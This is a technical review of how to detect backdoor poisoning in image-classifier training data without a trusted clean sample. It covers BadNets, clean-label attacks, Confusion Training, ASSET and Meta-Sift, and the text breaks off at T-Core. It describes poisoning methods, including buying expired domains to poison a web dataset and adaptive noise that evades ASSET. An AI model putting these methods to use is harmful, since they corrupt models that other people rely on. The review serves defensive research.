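# Detecting poisoned training data without a trusted clean sample, and why public data can fail as a substitute

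## The problem: checking training data with nothing trusted to compare it to

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training examples or adds new ones. Whoever trains the model unknowingly uses them, and the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made versions of some stop-sign photographs with a yellow square on the sign, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. A detector trained on the resulting data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on untouched data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it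 note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The doctored photographs are poisoned samples, training examples that an attacker has planted or altered to change what the trained model does. The yellow square is the trigger. The model learned a rule that a sign with a yellow square is a speed-limit sign, and this rule is called a backdoor. Speed-limit signs are the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

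The usual checks would not catch this, because developers test a model on examples they held back from training, and none of those contains the square. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain that accuracy stays high because nearly all of the training set is clean and a deep network has enough capacity to learn one more rule without losing the others. Gu and colleagues had in mind a dishonest contractor who trains the model for a customer, but an attacker only needs to be able to add examples to the training set, as anyone who contributes data can.

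### What an attacker can change

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes. Some attacks change only the labels, for instance by flipping them at random to make the model worse. Some change both the input and the label, as with the stop signs. Attacks that give poisoned samples wrong labels are called dirty-label attacks. Others change only the input and leave its correct label in place, and these are called clean-label attacks.

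A clean-label attack adds a trigger to some training images without changing their labels. For example, an attacker could lay a faint wave pattern over a tenth of the speed-limit signs and leave everything else alone. Because the pattern appears on no other class, the model can learn it as a cue for "speed limit". The attacker later lays the same pattern over a stop sign to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve attacks, including one of this kind. Another of the twelve also weakens the genuine features of the poisoned images, which pushes the model to rely on the trigger.

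*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning attack by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning increases the model's errors on all inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model get particular inputs wrong, and the attacker does not have to alter those inputs when the model is used. Backdoor poisoning ties the error to a trigger, so the attacker can cause it on any input they can add the trigger to. The survey also lists real-world cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. Neither case involved a hidden trigger. Most of the detectors that researchers have built are nonetheless for backdoors, which are harder to notice.

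The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and it is usually small: Yang and colleagues use rates from 0.1% to 5%. The share can be much higher within a single class. A clean-label attacker has to put every poisoned sample in the target class, so with ten classes of equal size, a poison rate of 1% means that a tenth of that class is poisoned. For data from the web, even much lower rates are a practical worry. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, which lists some 400 million captioned images by web address. An attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of the collection, about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains that the list still pointed to, and that would have been enough to cause a misclassification of the attacker's choice.

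### What the auditor has and does not know

In the setting that Yang and colleagues describe, the person checking the data (the auditor) has the whole suspect dataset, including its labels, and full control of training. The auditor can therefore pick an architecture and train a model just to inspect the data. The auditor does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what kind of attack was used, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target.

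The attacker has supplied some of the data but cannot interfere with the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, assume that the attacker also knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the defences the auditor might use. They still think the auditor has a "home field" advantage, because the attacker can't act after the data arrives and the auditor can then do anything with it.

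Xiang and colleagues divide the auditor's task into deciding whether the training set is poisoned and, if it is, finding and removing the poisoned samples. This differs from purification, which removes a backdoor from a model that has already learned it. Cleaning the dataset has the advantage that any model can be trained on it afterwards. Discarding the whole set would stop every attack but leave nothing to train on, so Han and colleagues require a defence to make the attack fail, keep the model about as accurate as clean data would have made it, and discard few examples.

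Many detectors give each sample a suspicion score, but it is hard to decide what score should count as poisoned without knowing the poison rate. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *ASSET* that some earlier methods took the rate as known and removed a fixed number of the most suspicious samples. Where the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlap, a wrong guess at the rate either leaves poison in or removes many clean samples.

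### Measuring a detector, and why most alarms can be false

The true positive rate (TPR) of a detector is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags. The meaning of precision depends on what a method selects. For a detector that picks out poisons, precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. For a method that picks out clean data, it is the share of selected samples that are clean.

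The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of inputs containing the trigger for which a trained model gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. After removing the samples a detector flags, researchers can retrain on the rest and measure the ASR again to see whether the poisoned samples it missed are enough to plant the backdoor.

Take a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. That sounds like a good detector. It flags 475 of the 500 poisoned images. It also flags 5% of the 49,500 clean ones, which is 2,475. So of 2,950 flags, 475 are right, or about 16%. The reason is just that there are 99 clean images for every poisoned one. In general, with π for the poison rate,

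precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here is the same detector on four training sets of 50,000 images.

| Poisoned images | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 2,375 | 2,375 | 50% |
| 500 (1%) | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 95 | 2,495 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0% |

The detector is the same in every row. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) state that TPR and FPR carry over from one pool of data to another, but precision does not. Their example is from finance, where they could check every alarm. A program scanned stock-index futures for the price jumps that follow official economic announcements. On the US Federal Reserve's calendar of meetings, where every candidate was a real announcement, all 126 of its detections were correct. On a pool of ordinary business days, where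 about one candidate in ten was real, 487 of its 596 detections were false. The program had an FPR of 36%, which the test on the Fed's calendar could not have revealed because that calendar contained no negatives.

This problem is an old one in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of which are traces of break-ins. Even an alarm that caught every break-in would need an FPR of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its warnings to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system far more than missed attacks do. The same holds for the 50,000 images. Raising the TPR from 95% to 100% increases precision from 16% to 17%, while cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% instead increases it to 49%.

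How much this matters depends on what the auditor does with the flags. If the auditor deletes every flagged image and trains on the rest, 5% of the clean data is lost, which may be acceptable as long as the losses are not concentrated in one class. If someone has to inspect each flag, five in six inspections are wasted, and if the auditor wants to accuse a supplier, those false flags could lead to a false accusation. It is also very hard to tell whether the data contains any poison at all. The detector raises 2,950 flags on the set with 500 poisoned images and 2,500 on a set with none, but a detector with an FPR of 5.9% would also raise 2,950 flags on clean data. An auditor who does not know the FPR exactly therefore cannot tell whether 2,950 flags indicate poison. Measuring the FPR requires running the detector on examples that are known to be clean.

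### What a clean reference set is for

A clean reference set is a collection of examples, known to be free of poison, that a detector uses for comparison. Papers also call it a base set, a hold-out set or an auxiliary dataset. Ideally it is in-distribution, meaning it was collected from the same source and in the same way as the clean part of the training data. It can be small. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, Yang and colleagues use 30 clean images per class, and Qi and colleagues use between 250 and 2,000 in all.

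The most basic use of a trusted sample is to show what normal data looks like. Unpoisoned images in the same class can vary widely. Speed-limit signs, for example, may be photographed by day or night, close up or far away, clean or rusty. Without a trusted sample, as Xiang and colleagues note, the auditor has no reliable baseline for how clean data behaves, and an unusual group of images could be either a natural subgroup or the attacker's work. Yang and colleagues use their clean images to tell the two apart. They train a network on the suspect data and extract each image's internal features, the numbers that a late layer of the network computes. They then try to rebuild each suspect image's features as a weighted mixture of the features of clean images from the same class. A remainder that the mixture cannot reproduce may only mean that the photograph is unusual, so they look for a remainder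 that many images in a class share, as images with the same trigger would.

The reference set also determines the alarm threshold. Yang and colleagues score their clean images the same way as the suspect ones, leaving each clean image out of the mixture used to rebuild it. They then set the threshold so that about one clean image in a hundred should exceed it, which does not require guessing the poison rate. Thirty images are too few to observe a one-in-a-hundred event directly, so they assume that clean scores follow a bell curve and estimate the tail from the scores' average and spread. This estimate becomes unreliable with only a handful of images per class.

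The auditor can also use the clean examples during training to expose the poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues give their clean images random labels and mix them heavily into the training. This breaks the ordinary link between an image's content and its label, but the link between trigger and target class survives, so the samples that the model still fits are suspicious. Pan and colleagues train the model to keep its loss (a measure of error) low on the clean set and high on the suspect data. Clean samples in the suspect data resemble the clean set, so their loss stays low, while the loss on poisoned samples rises.

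### Why there may be none, and what could take its place

An auditor can sometimes make a clean reference set. Qi and colleagues suggest taking and labelling one's own photographs, or getting data from a trusted source. This is easy enough for three kinds of road sign, but much harder for a dataset with thousands of categories. The auditor's own photographs may also differ systematically from those in the training set, a domain gap that introduces errors of its own.

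Zeng and colleagues describe a harder case, which they consider increasingly common, where all of the data comes from the internet or from vendors and the auditor has no trusted source. The auditor could verify some of the suspect examples by hand, but this is the original problem on a smaller scale. Every example adds work, and people checking by eye miss most clean-label poisons.

An auditor without a trusted clean set has several options. The auditor can try to sift out of the suspect data a subset clean enough to serve as the reference. Public data on a similar subject can replace the in-distribution examples if the domain gap is not too wide. The auditor can also use public data to train a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into numbers for comparison, as Han and colleagues do, and then verify only a few examples from the suspect set. Another option is to use an auxiliary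 model, already trained on other data, to check whether each label fits its image. Or the auditor can do without a reference, as Xiang and colleagues do, and look for traces of the attack in the suspect data alone.

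## Detectors that use a small clean set: Confusion Training and ASSET

Many early detectors trained a model on the suspect data in the usual way, then searched its internal features for images that differed from the rest of their class. They assumed latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean samples of a class form distinct groups in those features. Qi and colleagues showed that the groups can merge when the poison rate is low. An attacker can also merge them on purpose by adding the trigger to some extra images and leaving their labels correct, so that the trigger does not always appear with the target class label.

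Confusion Training and ASSET, two detectors from 2023, use a small clean set to change the training so that the model responds differently to clean and poisoned samples. They do not depend on the two kinds of samples forming separate groups by themselves.

### Confusion Training

Confusion Training, the method of Qi and colleagues, begins with a model trained on the suspect data in the ordinary way. This model has learned the honest classes and also the backdoor, if there is one. Training then continues with two batches of images at each step. One batch comes from the suspect data and keeps its labels. The other comes from the clean set, and every image in it gets a random wrong label. Each step changes the model so as to reduce

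loss = (1/λ) × (loss on the suspect batch) + (1 − 1/λ) × (loss on the mislabelled batch).

With λ set to 20, the mislabelled batch has nineteen times the weight of the suspect one.

Suppose the suspect data is the set of traffic signs with yellow squares. The suspect batches train the model to classify a red octagon as a stop sign, but the mislabelled batches train it much more strongly to give any other answer. No image in the clean set has a yellow square, so the mislabelled batches don't counteract the rule that a yellow square means a speed-limit sign. After 6,000 steps, the model gets most clean images wrong but still gives the poisoned ones the label the attacker chose. The auditor then runs the model on the whole suspect set and flags the images whose given labels it still predicts.

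The program draws new wrong labels at every step because a large network could memorise a fixed set along with all of the suspect data, and then every suspect image would look poisoned. It also never draws the correct label. A model guessing at random among ten classes would match the label of one clean image in ten, and excluding the correct label lowers that share. The program uses the first model's predictions, which are accurate enough for this purpose, to decide which label to avoid, so the clean images do not need labels.

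Qi and colleagues run six rounds of this. Each later round starts by training a new model on only the images the previous model fitted best. These make up half of the dataset in the second round, a fifth in the third, and a hundredth in the last. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all survive the cuts, they make up 0.3% of the data in the first round and 30% in the last. The program then flags images only in classes that appear to contain two distinct groups, which avoids false alarms in classes the attacker did not target. The procedure takes about twice as long as training a model once.

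On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 clean images and poison rates from 0.3% to 5%, Confusion Training had a TPR of at least 96% against each of eleven attacks, with an FPR between 0.3% and 3.5%. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, no attack had an ASR above 4%. An older detector that clusters each class's features found none of the poisoned images from three of the eleven attacks, which were designed to defeat latent separability.

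Even so, most of Confusion Training's flags could be wrong. In the test with a small patch as the trigger, it found all 150 poisoned images and also flagged about 500 clean ones, so roughly 23% of its flags were right. On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, its FPR was 2.2%, or 1,100 images, which is more than the roughly 650 it flagged in the poisoned dataset.

The method did better on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 5,000 clean images and a poison rate of 1%, it found at least 99.5% of the poisons in three attacks, with an FPR of about 0.1%, so about nine in ten flagged images were poisoned. Qi and colleagues suspect that clean images are harder for a model to memorise when there are more of them and the task is more complicated. On 600,000 feature records of harmless and malicious programs, the method found over 99% of the poisons with an FPR of 3%.

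Confusion Training was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. The auditor can still use one of the harder networks for the final model after cleaning the data with a different one.

### ASSET

Pan and colleagues also train a model on both the clean set and the suspect data, but they leave the clean images' labels alone and do not need to know them. Their method, ASSET (Active Separation via Offset), looks for model parameters θ that

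minimise (1/|B|) Σ L(f(x|θ)) over x in B − (1/|S|) Σ L(f(x|θ)) over x in S,

where B is the clean set, S is the suspect set, f(x|θ) is the model's output for image x, and L is a loss. The first term lowers the average loss on the clean set, and the minus sign in front of the second raises the average loss on the suspect set. In practice the program alternates between a step that lowers the loss on a batch of clean images and a step that raises it on a batch of suspect ones.

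A little algebra shows why this separates the poisons. Let π be the poison rate, C the average loss on the clean part of the suspect set, and P the average loss on the poisoned part. The average over the whole suspect set is then (1 − π)C + πP. If the clean set is in-distribution, its average loss is also about C, and the objective becomes

C − (1 − π)C − πP = π(C − P).

The two terms' effects on clean images almost cancel, leaving an objective that favors a high loss on poisoned images and a low loss on everything else. The cancellation fails if the clean set comes from another domain, because its loss is then no longer close to C. Poisoned images in the clean set also cause problems, because the first term then lowers the loss on poisoned images too.

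The loss that Pan and colleagues chose measures how strongly the model prefers some classes over others. A classifier gives each of its k classes a score, and the loss is the variance of these scores:

L = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where fᵢ is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. With three classes, scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. Training therefore pushes the model towards flat scores on clean images and uneven ones on poisons. This loss needs no labels at all. If the suspect data does have labels, the researchers instead maximise the usual classification error on it, which separates the poisons faster.

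#### Low poison rates and the inner loop

The factor π in the last formula is also the method's weakness. At a poison rate of 0.05%, a batch of suspect images usually contains no poisons, so the step that raises the loss acts almost entirely on clean images. Attacks that a model learns slowly cause a different problem because they require long training, during which a large network can memorise which images came from which set. The network then gives every suspect image a high loss, poisoned or not.

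Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, and they raise the loss only on those. The inner loop uses a model already trained on the suspect data to turn each image into a short list of numbers. A second network, too small to memorise individual images, then learns to output 0 for a batch from the clean set and 1 for the suspect batch. Clean images in the suspect batch resemble images the network has learned to mark 0, so it marks them 1 with little confidence, while it marks the poisons 1 with high confidence.

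The number of poisons varies between batches, so the program selects images by how far their scores lie from the bulk of their batch, instead of selecting a fixed share. It measures this distance with a statistic called adjusted outlyingness. The program can miss some poisons, but most of the images it selects should be poisoned.

With a patch trigger and a poison rate of 5%, the outer loop alone had a TPR of 39% and an FPR of 37%, which is hardly better than flagging images at random. Adding the inner loop raised the TPR to 99.5%. The researchers report two different FPRs for the full method on this attack, 5.24% in this comparison and 0.55% in their main results. At a poison rate of 20%, the outer loop alone found 97% of the poisoned images.

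The last step is to decide which losses indicate poisoning. Pan and colleagues assume that less than half of the data is poisoned, so they set aside the half with the highest losses and fit one bell curve to the rest. They use one curve rather than separate curves for clean images and poisons because, when poisons are rare, fitting two tends to split the clean images into two groups and ignore the poisons. They then flag every image in the full set whose loss would be extremely unlikely under the curve. The auditor does not have to guess the poison rate.

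### How the two compare

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against seven other detectors in 56 attack settings across three ways of training a model. Each detector that could use a clean set got the same 1,000 images, but ASSET got them without labels. The first group of tests used ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model from scratch on labelled images. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ASSET and Confusion Training, the strongest of the other seven.

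| Attack | Poison rate | Confusion Training: TPR / FPR | ASSET: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 5% | 99.0% / 3.7% | 99.5% / 0.6% |
| Blended (pattern mixed into the whole image) | 5% | 98.1% / 4.5% | 100% / 0.0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 10% | 95.8% / 2.6% | 90.7% / 8.1% |
| ISSBA (invisible trigger, different in each image) | 1% | 96.6% / 4.4% | 95.6% / 0.4% |
| Label Consistent (clean-label) | 1% | 100% / 9.0% | 96.2% / 0.8% |
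| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 1% | 95.2% / 5.4% | 96.6% / 0.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 0.0% / 5.5% | 92.0% / 0.3% |

Across the first six attacks, Confusion Training has a slightly higher average TPR than ASSET (97.5% against 96.4%), but ASSET has a lower average FPR (1.7% against 5.0%). The two methods differ much more on Narcissus, an attack that four of ASSET's five authors helped design. Narcissus reached an ASR of 99.7% with only 25 poisoned images. Confusion Training flagged about 2,800 images, none of them poisoned. ASSET found 23 of the 25 along with about 170 clean images, and retraining on the remaining data reduced the ASR to 9.7%.

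Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to Confusion Training's assumption that a model can still learn the trigger after random labels have disrupted the genuine patterns. This is plausible for a yellow square, which is unrelated to the shape of a stop sign. But the Narcissus trigger is a faint noise pattern optimised to look to the model like the genuine features of the target class, so random labels that stop the model from learning those features can also stop it from learning the trigger.

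Qi and colleagues recognise that an attacker could exploit this assumption, and they tested some attacks that might. In one, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the next class in the list, so the model has to recognise the original class first. Confusion Training still found 87% of the poisons. In another, the trigger is a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern, and Confusion Training found 84%. Retraining after removing the detected samples brought the ASR below 8% in both cases. These results answer part of the objection, but neither attack uses a trigger that imitates the target class, and the researchers did not test Narcissus.

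Another criticism is that Confusion Training depends heavily on the weights given to the two batches and on the poison rate. Pan and colleagues tested two attacks at rates from 0.05% to 50%. ASSET never left more than 17 poisoned images in the data. Confusion Training missed only one or two of 25 poisoned images at the lowest rate, but it missed 3,659 of 10,000 Blended images at 20%. At 50%, it missed all 25,000 in both attacks. They suspect that Confusion Training's settings suit only low rates. An attacker who contributes a small part of a large dataset could not reach 20%, so the failure on Narcissus is more serious for data from strangers.

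They also write that Confusion Training needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images. This does not apply to the final version, which generates its own labels. Qi and colleagues tested that version with as few as 250 images.

#### Other ways of training

In self-supervised learning, a model first learns from a large collection of unlabelled images, for example by learning to give two altered copies of a picture similar features. A small labelled set then trains only its last layer. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images, which Confusion Training cannot check because it compares predictions with labels. ASSET found between 91% and 97% of the poisons in three such attacks on CIFAR-10, with an FPR below 0.7%. The best of the other detectors found 26% on average. The third attack is the more informative test, because the other two hardly worked even without a defence. The third attack's ASR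 fell from 81% to 2.5% after ASSET cleaned the data.

In transfer learning, developers start from a model trained on other data and adapt it with a smaller dataset, which here contains the poison. Pan and colleagues adapted models trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 in four attack settings. ASSET's TPR was at least 95% in each, with an FPR of about 1% or less. Confusion Training's average TPR was 64%, mainly because it flagged nothing in one setting. On STL-10, another image dataset, it detected the same attack well and averaged 94%, close to ASSET's 97%. Pan and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlap more in the features of a model already trained on other data, which makes them harder to separate.

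### Where ASSET's results have not held up

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports later tests in which ASSET fell short of its published results on BadNets and Blended with the PreAct-ResNet18 network. Switching to the recommended ResNet-18 improved detection of both, but the TPR on some other attacks was still below 2%. ASSET's performance therefore also seems to depend on the network, though the ASSET paper does not present this as a limitation.

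Unequal class sizes cause more trouble. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used handwritten digits and made one digit more common than the other nine. They added a trigger to some images of the rarer digits and labelled them as the common one. When the common digit was twice as frequent as each of the others, ASSET found 88% of the poisons but also flagged 38% of the clean images. At a ratio of 100 to 1 it found a third of the poisons and flagged more than half of the clean images, and at 200 to 1 it flagged almost nothing. Lin and colleagues think that the largest class dominates the statistics that such detectors compute over the whole dataset. This may not be the full explanation, since 38% is a very high share of clean images to flag at a ratio of only 2 to 1. Still, the original tests used benchmarks with classes of equal size, which are rare in data gathered from the web.

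An attacker who knows how ASSET works can also alter the poisons to evade it. Pan and colleagues simulated an attacker who had the clean set, the suspect data and every detail of the detector, and who added noise to each poisoned image to lower its loss. ASSET's TPR fell to 61% on BadNets and 36% on Narcissus. The noise also weakened some of the attacks. Without any defence, the ASR of Narcissus dropped from nearly 100% to 25%. When the attacker did not know which network the auditor would use, ASSET still found at least 83% of the poisons in every attack.

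### How small the clean set can be

With a smaller clean set, Confusion Training still finds most poisons but wrongly flags many more clean images. Qi and colleagues reduced the clean set for CIFAR-10 from 2,000 images to 250, or 25 per class. The TPR stayed between 84% and 100%, but the FPR rose to between 11% and 21% on nine of the eleven attacks. On data with no poison, the FPR was 12.5%, or 6,250 images wrongly flagged. A small clean set represents each class less fully, so the wrong labels disrupt fewer of the genuine patterns and the model still fits many clean images. Yang and colleagues later re-tested the method with a clean set of about this size, 30 images per class.

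In the worst case, Confusion Training flagged 139 of 150 poisons and about 10,700 clean images, so only about one in 78 flagged images was poisoned. Even so, when the researchers deleted every flagged image and retrained, accuracy was about 92%, compared with about 94% without the deletions, and no attack had an ASR above 5.2%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and can lose a fifth of them with little effect on accuracy, but a smaller dataset might not be able to.

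ASSET appears to need far fewer clean images. With 5,000 of them, it found 99.5% of the BadNets poisons at an FPR of 0.2%. With only ten, it found 98.2% at an FPR of 1.0%, and it found all of the Blended poisons. Pan and colleagues varied the number of clean images only for these two attacks, both at a poison rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, and both with a fairly conspicuous trigger. They did not test ten clean images against Narcissus, which used only 25 poisons.

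## Making a clean set from the poisoned data: Meta-Sift and its successors

A clean reference set can be small, but many defences that use one fail when it contains even a little poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues tested five such defences with a clean set and with a set of the same size that contained some poisoned or mislabelled images.

The frequency detector finds poisoned images by the traces that triggers leave in their frequency spectrum. MNTD detects whether a finished model has a backdoor. It learns the difference from 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, which it trains using the reference set. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove the backdoor from a compromised model. MW-Net trains a model on data with many wrong labels, using the reference set to learn how much weight to give each example.

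| Defence | Bad images in the reference set | Measure | With a pure set | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | TPR | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | ASR after purification | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | ASR after purification | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model's accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

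AUC is the probability that MNTD rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The backdoor used to test Neural Cleanse and I-BAU had an ASR of 97.4% without any defence. Both methods add an artificial trigger to some of the reference images and train the model further to remove the link between trigger and target class. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images. Zeng and colleagues think this is why a few poisoned images, which reinforce that link, can outweigh them so easily.

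MW-Net was much less fragile. A fifth of its contaminated set had wrong labels, the same share as in the training data, and the model was still 12 percentage points more accurate than with no defence. The frequency detector's fall to 3.11% may also be an unlucky case. In another test, Zeng and colleagues drew its 100 reference images at random from data with a 5% poison rate, so about five would have been poisoned. The detector's TPR was 45%, compared with 89% for a pure set.

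They did not test Confusion Training or ASSET in this way. Confusion Training would probably perform worse, because a poisoned image in the clean set would get random labels like the others, which would weaken the trigger rule the method relies on.

An auditor could draw the reference set at random from the suspect data and hope it contains no poison. At a poison rate of 1%, 100 random images contain no poison about 37% of the time, and 1,000 random images almost always contain some. At a rate of 0.05%, 100 random images are clean 95% of the time. But the auditor doesn't know the poison rate and can't tell whether a particular draw is clean.

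### Human inspectors and simple programs

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people can pick out clean images. They recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A different attack had poisoned 10% of the images in each set. Three different inspectors checked each set, deciding whether each image was clean and matched its label.

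The inspectors missed about 8% of the flipped labels and 11% of the dirty-label backdoor images, but over 86% of the poisons when the attack changed only the input. They also rejected 9% of the clean images, so their decisions on input-only attacks were close to guesswork. If they inspected 900 clean images and 100 input-only poisons, about 818 clean images and 86 poisons would pass, and the share of poison would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. With dirty-label backdoors it would fall to about 1.3%, which is a big improvement but still more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU.

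The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how well people would do with larger images. Three of the five input-only attacks were versions of Narcissus, the team's own attack. Even so, relying on a quick look at each image to build a reference set would be risky.

Programs that search for unusual examples could in principle build a clean set by scoring every image and keeping the least unusual ones. Zeng and colleagues used five existing methods to select 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 under each of twelve attacks. Of the 60 resulting selections, only one was completely clean, and 25 contained a larger share of poison than a random selection would have.

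One method assumes that a model learns backdoored images quickly, so it keeps the images with the highest loss early in training. This failed against random label flipping, where the mislabelled images had the highest loss and made up about 90% of the selection. Another method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and keeps the images closest to it. Against Narcissus, all 100 images it chose from the target class were poisoned. The Narcissus trigger imitates the target class, so it probably made the poisoned images look more typical than the clean ones.

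### How Meta-Sift works

Meta-Sift, which Zeng and colleagues propose instead, relies on the errors a model makes on data it has not seen. Suppose a model has trained only on clean traffic signs. It classifies a stop sign with a yellow square sticker as a stop sign, but the attacker has labelled that image "speed limit", so the loss is high. If the training data includes some of the stickered signs, the model learns to associate the sticker with "speed limit", and its loss on the remaining ones drops. The loss on the held-out images should therefore be highest when they include all the poisoned ones.

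Meta-Sift looks for the split that produces this result. Let B be the part of the dataset that the model trains on. The task is to

choose B to maximise Σ L(θ*(B), z) over z outside B,

where θ*(B) minimises Σ L(θ, z) over z in B.

Here z is a labelled image, and L(θ, z) is the loss on z of a model with parameters θ. The second line trains a model on B. The first line searches for the B whose model has the highest loss on the data outside B. This is called a bilevel optimisation because one optimisation problem sits inside another.

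The loss would also be high if B contained the poisons and left out the clean images, so Zeng and colleagues require B to contain at least half of the dataset. This favours the clean part as long as most of the data is clean. B must also contain the same number of images from each class.

#### From splits to weights

A dataset of 50,000 images has 2 to the power of 50,000 possible splits, far too many to try. Meta-Sift gives each image i a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 instead, and the problem becomes

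maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ*(v), zᵢ),

where θ*(v) minimises Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ).

Each image has a weight from 0 to 1, which is the share of it that counts towards training. The rest counts towards the held-out loss, so an image with a weight of 0.7 counts 70% towards training and 30% towards the held-out loss. Because the weights can change by small amounts, the program can improve them step by step, just as it trains a neural network.

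Optimising 50,000 separate weights would still be slow, so Zeng and colleagues use a small second network that takes an image's current loss and outputs its weight. A network with 100 nodes was enough, and it has far fewer parameters than the dataset has images.

The program first trains the model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1. It then goes through the data once more. For each batch of images, it

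1. makes a trial update of the model with the current weights,
2. chooses which of the model's last few layers to use in the next calculation, since using all of them would take too long,
3. adjusts the weighting network to raise the trial model's loss on images with low weights, and
4. returns to the model from before the trial and updates it with the new weights.

The trial update lets the program estimate how changing one image's weight would affect the model's loss on the others. Most weights start near 1 and the training is short, so most images stay in the training part. This replaces the explicit rule that B must contain at least half of the data.

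#### Combining several runs

Zeng and colleagues call the trained model and its weighting network a Sifter. They train five Sifters, each from a different random start. Each one then assigns a weight to a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. A clean image should keep a high weight under such changes more reliably than a poisoned one. Meta-Sift averages each image's five weights and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

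This step greatly increases the number of clean images the auditor gets. In a test with BadNets at a 5% poison rate, the largest completely clean selection grew from 1,550 images with one Sifter to 5,170 with five, but only to 5,330 with ten. Without the altered copies, the largest completely clean selection was 280 images.

### How clean Meta-Sift's selections were

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images under each of the twelve attacks, and none of them was poisoned in any of three runs. Zeng and colleagues report the same result for datasets of traffic signs and celebrity faces and for three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They excluded attacks that had not worked on those datasets.

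These attacks poisoned between 10% and 33% of the target class, or 20% of the whole dataset when they had no single target. The selections were also clean at lower rates, but some of those tests were easier. When only 1% of the target class is poisoned, 100 images chosen from it at random will all be clean about 37% of the time. At 40%, the method selected no poisons under any attack. At 50%, where clean images were no longer the majority, it selected 24% to 63% as many poisons as random selection would have.

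The sifted images worked well as a reference set for other defences. With them, the frequency detector had a TPR of 88.5% against BadNets, compared with 89.3% with images known to be clean. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 10.7% with the sifted images and 12.6% with the known-clean ones. The sifted set may have done slightly better with I-BAU because Meta-Sift tends to select images that keep their high weights when it alters them.

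*Q-Detection* (2025), which proposes a partly quantum-based alternative, calls Meta-Sift the state of the art but says its bilevel optimisation requires a lot of computation. On small datasets the amount is modest. Each of the five Sifters took about 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, whereas three of the five older methods needed a trained model that took 90 minutes to train. Zeng and colleagues regard memory as the bigger problem, because the program stores several Sifters and altered datasets. They ran it on ten-class subsets of ImageNet rather than on the whole dataset at once. Each subset took ten minutes, so covering all thousand classes would take about 17 hours.

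The method also can't supply enough data to train a good final model. Across datasets and attacks, it could reliably select only about 5% of the images before poisons began to appear. On the traffic signs, it could select about 2,000 images under Narcissus and 4,000 under an attack that relabelled one class as another. Either amount is enough for the defences above, which need at most 1,000.

### Topological invariance sifting in T-Core

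In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a developer with little computing power who downloads an encoder (a ready-made feature extractor) and trains only three small layers on top of it. An attacker may have poisoned the encoder, the new data or both.

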